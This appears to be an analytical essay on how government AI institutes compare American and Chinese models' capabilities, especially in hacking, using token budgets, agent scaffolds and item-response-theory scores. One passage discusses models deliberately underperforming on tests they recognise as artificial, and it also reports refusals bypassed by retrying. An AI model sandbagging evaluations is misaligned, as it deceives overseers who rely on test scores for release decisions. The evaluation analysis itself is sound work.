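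Lyptus also estimates that the length of task the best models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, going from 3.1 to 10.5 hours would take about 1.8 doublings, or ten months. The gap Lyptus measured between the best closed models and the open-weight GLM-5 was also 5.7 months, so a fivefold increase in budget made more difference than that gap. Two institutes that tested the same model with different budgets could easily disagree about which country was ahead.

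UK AISI and Irregular found a similar effect when they reran some of their private hacking tests with much larger budgets. According to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers typically allow. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. To illustrate this, UK AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is a little over five points per doubling, so the next five points would require 100 million tokens, and the five after that 200 million.

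Larger token budgets are affordable for a single attempt but expensive across a whole baseline. At 50 million tokens, UK AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average, and always less than $60. A reliable score requires many tasks and several attempts at each. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000 for one model, and a baseline has to cover dozens of models and be repeated as new ones appear.

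Irregular suggests choosing a budget by calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a model succeeds once in 50 attempts at $2 each, once in 4 attempts at $10 each, and once in 3 attempts at $40 each. A success then costs $100, $40 and $120 respectively, so the $10 budget is the most efficient. This is a sensible way to avoid wasting money, but it identifies the budget that a thrifty attacker would choose, whereas an intelligence service that wanted one particular target would willingly pay the $120.

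No one has found the token budget at which the scores stop rising. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes tests of seven models on two cyber ranges, where raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. However, UK AISI notes that results from METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, suggest that some software engineering tasks do not benefit in the same way.

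A model also needs agent software, which testers call a scaffold or harness. The model only produces text, so the software runs the commands the model writes, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. The software may also summarize earlier work so that the model doesn't lose track, as UK AISI's did in its tests with larger budgets. CAISI generally uses a simple, standard agent. CAISI reports that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, agent software and budget.

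Better agent software can considerably improve a weaker model's performance. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites AgentFlow, a project that searched automatically for such software and greatly improved the performance of an open-weight model. The paper points out that this software becomes a commodity once someone publishes it. An attacker using a freely available model may then have better tools than the testers had when they scored that model.

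Safeguards can lower a score too, because a refusal counts as a failure. Some safeguards are separate filters on a model's inputs and outputs, while others are refusals that the developer trained into the model. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of three leading American models with the filters switched off. It left the trained refusals in place in every model, although anyone who has a model's weights can remove them. These refusals probably had little effect on GLM-5.2's scores, at least in hacking, since it never refused in ten trials that required it to build a working attack on a web browser component. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, sometimes refused UK AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers tried again a few times until it complied.

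A harder problem is that a model may perform worse on tests than it can. Tests often look artificial, and a model may detect this and behave differently. It could underperform because its developer trained it to, or because its training accidentally rewarded poor results in such situations. Testers can't distinguish these causes from a low score alone. They can look for odd patterns, such as a model failing easy tasks while solving harder ones, or check whether the score changes when they make the test more realistic. If they have the weights, they can also train the model briefly on similar tasks and see whether its score rises more than such brief training could explain. None of these checks can prove that a model is performing as well as it can.

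The proposed use of the baseline makes this worse. Most developers now want high scores because they attract customers. If a high score on a hacking test led to a mandatory examination and a delayed release, developers would have a reason to want a low one. Testers should then be most suspicious of models that score just below the threshold, and of models that are much worse at hacking than their general programming ability would suggest.

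### What people add to a model after the test

Even a perfect test covers only the tools and methods available when it is run. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls improvements that come from outside the model "non-model gains" and distinguishes three kinds. Inference gains come from using more computing power while the model is working, as in the token budget experiments. Systems gains come from additions such as agent software, or from further training for a narrow purpose. Asset gains come from combining a model with something its developer doesn't have, such as classified data on software flaws or dangerous pathogens.

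All three can narrow the gap between the best models and the rest. Goemans and colleagues report that a new way of combining many attempts let a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model match o3-mini, a larger OpenAI reasoning model. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, a generally better model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Their main example of systems gains is Google's Big Sleep, which gave a model a code browser and a debugger and became the first AI agent to find a previously unknown software flaw. They also mention a Chinese state-sponsored group that built an elaborate attack system around Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025.

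The gains from adding assets such as specialized data are the hardest to estimate, because their holders keep them secret. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialized data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would have. CAISI's classified tests can measure what American secrets add to a model, but not what a foreign intelligence service would gain by adding its own secrets to the same downloaded weights.

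A single test before release can therefore go out of date even if the model never changes. If the model is open-weight, everyone who downloaded it can use a new technique immediately. Goemans and colleagues want developers to keep testing models after release, watch public leaderboards and code-sharing sites for new techniques, and forecast how much further a model's abilities could be extended. They also suggest asking what an actor with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than what the model can do in general. For example, a tester could estimate what a criminal group with $10,000 and a month could do with it.

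Goemans and colleagues discuss the objection that the underlying model still limits what a system can do. Most of the impressive systems, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They accept this, and want to supplement the testing of models, not replace it. They answer that cheaper improvements let more people reach a dangerous level of ability even if the highest level doesn't rise. That seems right, and it matters particularly for a baseline, because officials want to know what is already widely available. However, nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, and some of the paper's proposals would move part of the responsibility from model developers to cloud providers and the companies that build products on top of models.

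A government that kept a baseline would need to retest old models whenever a much better technique appeared. This is easy for open-weight models, because the files never change, but harder for closed models, because developers withdraw old versions. After a few years, the record might contain up-to-date scores for old Chinese models but outdated scores for the American models they were meant to be compared with.

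### Making domestic and foreign scores comparable

Testers who want to compare models have to treat them alike, and this can conflict with getting the best out of each. UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in the main set of hacking tests it uses to track progress. It acknowledges that this limit and its simple agent software cause its tests to understate what models can do. Without the limit, the best models would succeed so often that the tests could no longer measure how long a task they can handle. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* applies the same limit to open-weight and closed models, with five attempts at each of 70 tasks. The institute then repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens per task and a fuller set of 96 tasks, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

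That second run is valuable because newer models tend to benefit more from extra tokens, so two models that look equal under a low token limit might perform differently under a high one. A baseline can use the standard run to rank models and the second run to show how much dangerous capability the ranking misses.

Testers also need to count tokens in the same way. CAISI uses a weighted total in which each token the model writes counts as 1, each new token it reads adds 0.23, and every token it reads, whether new or repeated, adds 0.02. Suppose a model writes 400,000 tokens and reads 10 million, of which 1 million are new. Its weighted total is 400,000 + 230,000 + 200,000, or 830,000, which is within the 1 million that CAISI allows on some tests. A plain count of the same run would be 10.4 million. The gap between CAISI's limit and UK AISI's 50 million total tokens may therefore be much smaller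 than it looks, because agents constantly reread their own history. UK AISI has asked testers to publish their limits on tokens, steps, cost and time. For a shared baseline, they would also need to publish how they count tokens.

The same number of tokens costs much more with some models than with others. UK AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt on a cyber range costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make 71 with DeepSeek. Extra attempts help a lot if the model succeeds one time in fifty, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step. Comparing models at equal cost rather than equal tokens would therefore make the Chinese models look somewhat stronger.

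Other biases work in the same direction. UK AISI says it probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to tune its set-up for them. CAISI did not remove trained refusals from the Chinese models or train them further for hacking, as a determined attacker could. American developers, meanwhile, can advise testers on how to get the best performance from their models and supply versions without filters.

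Other biases make Chinese models look stronger relative to American ones than they are. Any developer can inflate its scores by training on public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident. When CAISI used a private programming test, it found GLM-5.2 weaker than Z.ai had claimed. American models may also lose more points to trained refusals, since CAISI found them more reluctant than Chinese models to answer sensitive biological questions. And if American companies hold back stronger models than Chinese companies do, a comparison of released models will understate the American lead.

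Institutes could measure some of these biases. For example, UK AISI could spend a month tuning agent software for one Chinese model, removing the model's refusals, and training it on tasks similar to those in the test. It could then compare the model's new score with its standard one. If the improvement were equal to two months of progress, officials could subtract about two months from the American lead on standard tests, unless the same effort improved American models just as much.

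## Turning many test results into one capability scale

Each test gives the percentage of tasks that a model solved, and a model that does well on one test may do badly on another. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, it combined results like these into one score per model, then used the scores to estimate how many months apart the models were. It concluded in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models.

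CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains. It committed to its overall set of tests in advance, so it could not drop one because V4 Pro did well on it. Two of the nine are held out, meaning their owners keep them private so that models cannot train on the answers. One is PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting a program in another programming language. The other is a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, although a few outsiders may have seen them. The hacking test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, has 285 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve hidden text.

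| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held-out) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
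| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| **All five** | **CAISI's combined score** | **1260** | **999** | **800** |

### From answers to a score

CAISI compared the models using a method based on item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. IRT estimates the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together, from which questions each test-taker answered correctly. Average scores could not be used to compare models that took different tests. Averaging also treats a rise from 95% to 96% on a school mathematics test the same as a rise from 45% to 46% on a hacking test.

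CAISI chose the one-parameter version because it is simple and predicts results well. Each AI model has an ability θ (theta) and each task has a difficulty δ (delta). The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is 1 higher, it succeeds 73% of the time, and if it is 3 higher, 95%.

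The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The odds are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, dividing one model's odds by the other's cancels the difficulty and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂). A given difference in ability therefore multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task.

Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand, so testers estimate them from a grid with a row for each model, a column for each task, and a 1 or 0 for success or failure. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a project that collects evaluation results in a common format, includes one such grid with 55 models and 350 questions. A computer then calculates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the grid. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves many such tasks gets a high ability. Models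 can be given different sets of tests, as long as the sets overlap enough. CAISI's estimates covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

CAISI gave each of the five domains equal weight in the fit, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. Otherwise, the 489 problems in SWE-Bench Verified would far outweigh the 30 in OTIS-AIME. If the fit used only the nine benchmarks in the table, this weighting would give each OTIS-AIME problem about eleven times the weight of each SWE-Bench Verified problem.

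Finally, CAISI converts abilities to points on a scale where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by 10, as in chess ratings. The zero is arbitrary and only differences between scores are meaningful, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the probabilities.

GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, V4 Pro's odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, a success rate of 93%. GPT-5.5 should succeed 61% of the time on a harder task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, and 99% of the time on an easier task that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time.

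The percentages in the table make the gaps look much smaller, because a benchmark mixes tasks of very different difficulty, which partly hides the gap. On the hacking test, GPT-5.5's 71% and V4 Pro's 32% give GPT-5.5 odds of success only about five times as high. Suppose that of every 100 hacking tasks, both models always solve 18, neither ever solves 15, and V4 Pro solves 21% of the remaining 67. With 14 times the odds, GPT-5.5 would solve 79% of those 67. The totals would be 32 and 71, as in the table.

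### From a score to months

CAISI measures how far Chinese models lag behind American ones by comparing their scores with the American trend. It counts a model as frontier if it scored higher than every earlier model from the same country, and fits a straight line through the frontier models' scores by release date. The lag is the number of months between a Chinese model's release and the date when the American trend line reached the same score. V4 Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released eight months earlier, in August 2025.

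If GPT-5 stood at about 800 points, the American frontier gained 460 points in the eight and a half months to GPT-5.5, or about 54 a month. CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of 28 points either way, or only about two weeks of progress at that rate. But the frontier gained only about 33 points a month up to Opus 4.6 in February, then more than 100 a month up to GPT-5.5. If V4 Pro were measured just before and just after the release of GPT-5.5, its lag in months would be the same, but its gap in points would more than double.

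A lag also depends on how the analyst treats the time between releases. Suppose one American model scored 780 nine months ago and the next scored 850 six months ago. A Chinese model that scores 800 today is nine months behind the last model it beats but six months behind the next one up. A straight line between the two American scores gives a lag of about eight months. scaling01 describes these choices in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers fitted lines because the other two methods overestimate or underestimate the lag.

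The choice changes the estimated lag in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a rival scale from Epoch AI. For the first five months of 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones. It refitted the index many times on randomly resampled scores and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score instead, the lag was six months. A third method divides the average gap, 8 points, by the frontier's rate of improvement, which Epoch AI estimates at 14 points a year since September 2024. This gives a lag of about seven months.

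The same lag can also mean very different gaps in ability, because some abilities improve faster than others. Suppose the best hacking scores rise by 60 points a month and the best mathematics scores by 10. A model eight months behind in both would trail the leader by 480 points in hacking and 80 in mathematics. The leader's odds of success would be about 16 times the model's in hacking, but only about 1.6 times in mathematics. An official worried about what attackers can do needs to know the gap in points as well as the lag in months.

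An overall lag can also hide different lags in different domains. CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 fits a separate scale for hacking. The model matched an American model from six months earlier overall, but one from four months earlier in hacking. Hacking itself seems to involve more than one ability, because UK AISI's results, summarized in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), show a somewhat longer gap on whole simulated attacks than on narrow tasks.

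"Eight months behind" means behind the best American models. OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-5.4 mini came out only a month before V4 Pro, and CAISI scored it slightly lower, at 749.

### Why DeepSeek's tests and CAISI's disagree

CAISI read DeepSeek's published results as putting V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. But *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, acknowledges that the model falls slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in reasoning, and estimates that it trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". The Council on Foreign Relations considered this estimate broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months. DeepSeek and the American government therefore disagree by less than the difference between two months and eight suggests.

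V4 Pro does very well on several of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report. Trilogy AI's *The Gap Closes Again* quotes a score of 93.5 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, against 88.8 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek also published some unflattering results, such as V4 Pro's score of 57.9 on a test of factual recall, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.6.

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests, and neither side necessarily made a measurement error. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, when it checked its set-up. On six of CAISI's nine tests, V4 Pro either beats Opus 4.6 or comes within five percentage points of it. Judged on those six alone, V4 Pro would look roughly equal to an American model from February. On the other three (hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2), it is 14 to 17 points behind, and DeepSeek's report includes none of those three.

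One possible reason is that Chinese developers tune their models to do well on public tests. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly for this reason. That would explain the results on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, but not obviously the result on the hacking test, which is public. Or V4 Pro may be weaker at hacking, long programming jobs and abstract puzzles than at exam questions, in which case both sets of tests are accurate but measure different abilities.

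CAISI's results cannot separate these explanations, because its private tests also measure different skills from the public ones. To separate them, CAISI could write secret questions of the same kind and difficulty as those in a public test. If V4 Pro's score fell much more than American models' scores on the new questions, tuning would be the more likely explanation.

### What can go wrong with a single score

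Measurement theorists value the one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model, partly because under it a comparison between two test-takers should not depend on which questions they answer. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* lists this property among the reasons for the Rasch model's special status. V4 Pro's results are hard to reconcile with this property, since it equals Opus 4.6 on one set of questions and falls far behind on another.

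Epoch's index has the same weakness. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind it, says that a single number cannot capture a model's capabilities and that the index uses one for simplicity. The paper compares each model's actual scores with those predicted from its overall ability. The predictions were good on most benchmarks with enough data. But Anthropic's models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's showed the opposite pattern. A single score is reasonable for ranking models, but a government that fears one particular ability should base its rule on a scale for that ability, as CAISI's separate hacking scale would allow.

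Mathematics officially has a fifth of the weight, but its tests barely contribute to the ranking, and the other four domains largely decide the score. V4 Pro, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini all scored 90% or more on all three mathematics tests. PUMaC has 55 questions, so the one-point difference on it between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 is less than one question. When every model solves a task, lowering the task's estimated difficulty always improves the fit, so the estimate falls towards minus infinity, as *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) explains. A much harder mathematics test could move V4 Pro up or down. CAISI kept the same three tests in July.

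That paper also suggests adaptive testing, in which a computer chooses each question based on the model's previous answers, so that strong models skip easy questions that would reveal little about them. This could make a baseline much cheaper, since testers would not have to run every model on every task.

Equal weights are easy to explain, but they are still a judgement, because a defence ministry and a science ministry would reasonably weight abstract puzzles and hacking differently. The set of tests also changes. By July CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in a web browser component into a working attack. If a lag differs between the two reports, the change in tests could therefore explain part of the difference. CAISI can limit this problem by refitting all models together, old and new, whenever it changes the set.

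V4 Pro's hacking score is weaker evidence than its other scores. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 challenges and used the IRT model to estimate its score on all of them. If V4 Pro solves half the medium challenges it tries, the IRT model predicts that it would solve about half the other medium ones. This works if the untried challenges require much the same skills, but the estimate will be too low or too high if they include a type of hacking at which V4 Pro is unusually good or bad. The score matters more than most because it is one of the three that put V4 Pro well behind Opus 4.6. CAISI marks it as an estimate in both reports, but the July report gives it no margin of error, although it gives one for every score CAISI measured directly.

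The margins of error on CAISI's combined scores are probably too narrow. IRT assumes that once you know a model's ability, knowing whether it succeeded on one task doesn't help you predict whether it will succeed on another. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and found that this assumption fails for some questions. The problems in SWE-Bench Verified come from just 12 software projects, so a model that understands one project well may solve many of its problems. The IRT fit would count each of those successes as separate evidence of the model's ability.

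The small number of models is also a concern. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations under 18,000 conditions, based on six popular benchmarks. It found that the faster methods of fitting IRT models can rank AI models unreliably when there are few of them, or when their abilities are bunched together or skewed. CAISI has 35, mostly leading models rather than a broad sample. This is a good argument for its choice of the simplest version of IRT, which estimates only one number for each task from those 35 results.

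CAISI is aware of problems like these. It helped write NIST guidance which warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can rest on unstated assumptions and misjudge uncertainty. But even a perfect margin of error would describe only the tests that CAISI chose, so a margin of two weeks is not evidence against the objection that it should have chosen different ones.

### Rival indices and an interested evaluator

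Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a more flexible version of IRT that gives each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty, because some benchmarks separate models more sharply than others. A model has to gain about 13 points on Epoch's index to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, an earlier set of abstract puzzles, but about 35 points to do the same on WeirdML, a machine-learning test of the same average difficulty. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. To limit the effect of saturated tests, it leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%.

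CAISI has better control over its data than Epoch does. It uses results on individual tasks and gives each model the same token budget and agent software. Epoch uses each model's overall score on each benchmark. According to Ho and colleagues, Epoch ran some of the tests itself and took other results from outside sources, whose testers often used different software for different models.

The two indices roughly agree on the order of the models but not on the spacing between them. Opus 4.6 is 64% of the way from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 on Epoch's index, which is close to its position by release date (70%). It is only about 43% of the way on CAISI's scale, which makes GPT-5.5 look like a bigger jump. This is probably because GPT-5.5 improved most on hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, which CAISI's set of tests emphasizes. Epoch's margins of error are wide enough that some of the difference could be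 noise.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. This is close to CAISI's estimate of eight months, even though the two organisations used different tests and rules.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a private company that compares AI models, seems to conflict more directly with CAISI's results. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI's chart shows the American lead widening, while the gap on the Artificial Analysis index has stayed fairly steady. In its text, CAISI makes a milder claim, that the American frontier "tends to lead" by roughly eight months. A lag that stays constant in months becomes a growing gap in points if progress speeds up.

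The scales may explain some of the rest. The Artificial Analysis index averages percentage scores from several tests, so the gap between two models can stay the same while the gap in their odds of success widens. Suppose two models score 50% and 60%, and their successors score 85% and 95%. The gap is 10 percentage points both times, but on CAISI's scale it would grow from 70 points to 210. The larger number is a better guide to some dangers. For example, a model that gets each step of a 20-step attack right 95% of the time will complete the attack without error 36% of the time, compared with 4% for a model that is right 85% of the time at each step.

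Percentage gaps between combined scores can mislead even more. Caixin Global (2026) reported near parity between the two countries, citing a 2.7% gap in Stanford's *AI Index Report*. Such a percentage means little unless the scale has a natural zero. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro is 37% of GPT-5.5's score. If CAISI added 10,000 points to every score, the lead would fall to 4% without any change in the models.

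The Decoder also suspects CAISI of having a political agenda. CAISI does have an interest, since its parent department wants American AI to dominate, but there is some good evidence against the charge. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, used the settings that DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results. It also published findings that favour DeepSeek, including that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Dropping ARC-AGI-2 in July removed one of V4 Pro's worst results. DeepSeek itself estimates a gap of three to six months, so it is hard to believe that CAISI invented one. That estimate is closer to CAISI's eight months than to the gap of around 3%, the lowest on record, reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) by the Chinese state newspaper China Daily.

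Committing in advance still allows some kinds of bias. An evaluator who already expects Chinese models to be weak at hacking and private programming tests can choose those tests before seeing any new results. CAISI said in May that it would publish a fuller account of its method, and its July report added a page on the statistics. If it also released its task-by-task results, without the text of the private questions, outsiders could refit the scale with their own weights and see how much of the eight-month lag remained.

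## How far apart American and Chinese models have measured

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from a series of government assessments of Chinese models that began in September 2025. Government and private testers have since put the best Chinese or open-weight models roughly four to nine months behind the best American or closed ones. The gap depends heavily on the task and is largest when a model has to carry out a long attack or build a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw).

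### The first comparisons, in 2025

CAISI's September 2025 report on DeepSeek covered R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. In December, CAISI published scores for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November, alongside the earlier ones. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved and includes gpt-oss, an American open-weight model from OpenAI.

| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
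|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 16.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 26.7 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 25.4 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 72.6 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| OTIS-AIME (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 58.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

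DeepSeek V3.1 scored within a point of GPT-5 on general knowledge but 33 points below it on Cybench. Kimi K2 Thinking beat Opus 4, an American model from May 2025, in science and mathematics but lost to it on both hacking tests and the software test. The Chinese models were competitive at answering questions but well behind at using tools to complete a job.

CAISI called K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. That description fits the Cybench results, where the two models tied, better than the CVE-Bench results, where K2 Thinking scored 14 points higher. Both also scored below gpt-oss, an open American model, on Cybench, so comparing open with closed models isn't quite the same as comparing Chinese with American ones.

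CAISI did not convert these scores into months, but Epoch AI's general index allows a rough estimate. On that index, K2 Thinking scores 145.6. The American frontier passed that level between Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 (144.6) and o3 in mid-April (147.1), so K2 Thinking was about seven months behind. The margin of error is large, ranging from roughly the level of a December 2024 model to above GPT-5.

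CAISI also found that K2 Thinking repeated the Chinese Communist Party's talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. A month after its release, K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads as R1 had at the same point.

### Two studies of GLM-5.2

In July 2026, CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. Its overall ability was similar to GPT-5.2's (December 2025), and its hacking ability was similar to Opus 4.6's (February 2026).

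Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, no better than V4 Pro, while Opus 4.8 scored 61% and Mythos Preview scored 80%. On the public science test GPQA-Diamond, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both scored 91%.

Describing China's lag in hacking as four months makes the gap look smaller than the scores do. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available marks, GPT-5.5 earned 41% and Mythos Preview earned 57%. The best American models improved sharply in April, after the release of the model that GLM-5.2 matched.

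UK AISI's study, also from July, used different tests and found a similar result. Each of its 70 tasks tests a narrow skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The institute sorted the tasks by the experience a person would need: 18 for technical people with little security knowledge, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. The study provides the least evidence about expert-level attacks, which matter most, because it had only eight tasks at that level.

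UK AISI also ran both models on its cyber ranges. The one it reports in most detail, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines on four subnetworks. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, by UK AISI's estimate. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI therefore estimated the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

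That summary warrants caution for two reasons. V4-Pro did worse on "The Last Ones" than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and behind the frontier even when it was new, so V4-Pro lagged the frontier by more than seven months on long attacks. The older figure of six to ten months comes from internal tests, so outsiders can't check how much of the narrowing came from better Chinese models rather than from changes in the tests or the models compared.

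The open-weight models also cost less for the same result. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the same comparison between Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro, the costs were $12.50 and $0.28.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

On 23 July, a few days before Kimi K3's weights were due for release, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint preliminary assessment of the model. They tested only its hacking ability, and ran only some of their usual tests because of how K3 was hosted.

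The published text gives no average ExploitBench score for the leading American models. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, which summarizes a newspaper story, puts it at 76.2%. The table includes that figure and The Decoder's report that GLM-5.2 never achieved full code execution either.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
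| Tasks with full code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Full code execution, the most serious outcome of an exploit, means that the attacker can run any program on the target. ExploitBench awards up to 16 marks for each flaw, starting with easier steps such as crashing the browser component. A score of 32% averages about five marks per flaw, so K3 could often start an exploit but never finish one. Forty-one failures in a row are strong evidence of a real gap, since a model with a 7% chance of success on each task would fail all 41 only about one time in twenty.

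The results of the network attack were less one-sided. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already done this, the best of them in six and seven attempts out of ten. K3's other nine attempts must have ended at about step 15 on average. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is the better measure of K3's ability. The single success still matters, though. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

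They also listed how the range differs from a real network. The range has no defenders and no running security software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The designers made sure a path to the end existed. A real company might have no such path, or might notice the intruder at step 3.

K3's position on CAISI's overall hacking scale is much less certain than other models' because it rests on ExploitBench alone. Scores on that test also vary somewhat. The joint assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24%, whereas CAISI had reported 21.4%, with a margin of 0.9 points, two weeks earlier. Neither report explains the difference.

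Some security researchers who use these models complain that the token limits cause tests to understate what the models can do. They argue that K3 writes a lot, so it probably used up its 100 million tokens on the network attack while still making progress. This is plausible, because UK AISI has seen no plateau up to that limit and admits that it probably underestimates open-weight models slightly. At equal cost, GLM-5.2 would also get almost twice as many tokens as Opus 4.6.

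The complaint does not explain the ExploitBench result as easily. When CAISI ran that test on GLM-5.2, it limited messages to 300 per task instead of limiting tokens, so wordiness would not have lowered a model's score. If K3 took the test under the same rule, a larger token budget would not have raised its score from zero to anywhere near 20. According to TechInformed, Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, so other testers can now check the result.

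### Why the lag is longer on long attacks

A narrow task ends when the model finds one flaw or solves one puzzle. The steps in "The Last Ones" form a chain, so a model that can't get past step 12 is never tested on steps 13 to 32. One missing skill can therefore keep it from completing most of the range, while the same weakness might make it fail only two or three tasks in a set of 70 separate ones. GLM-5.2, for example, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

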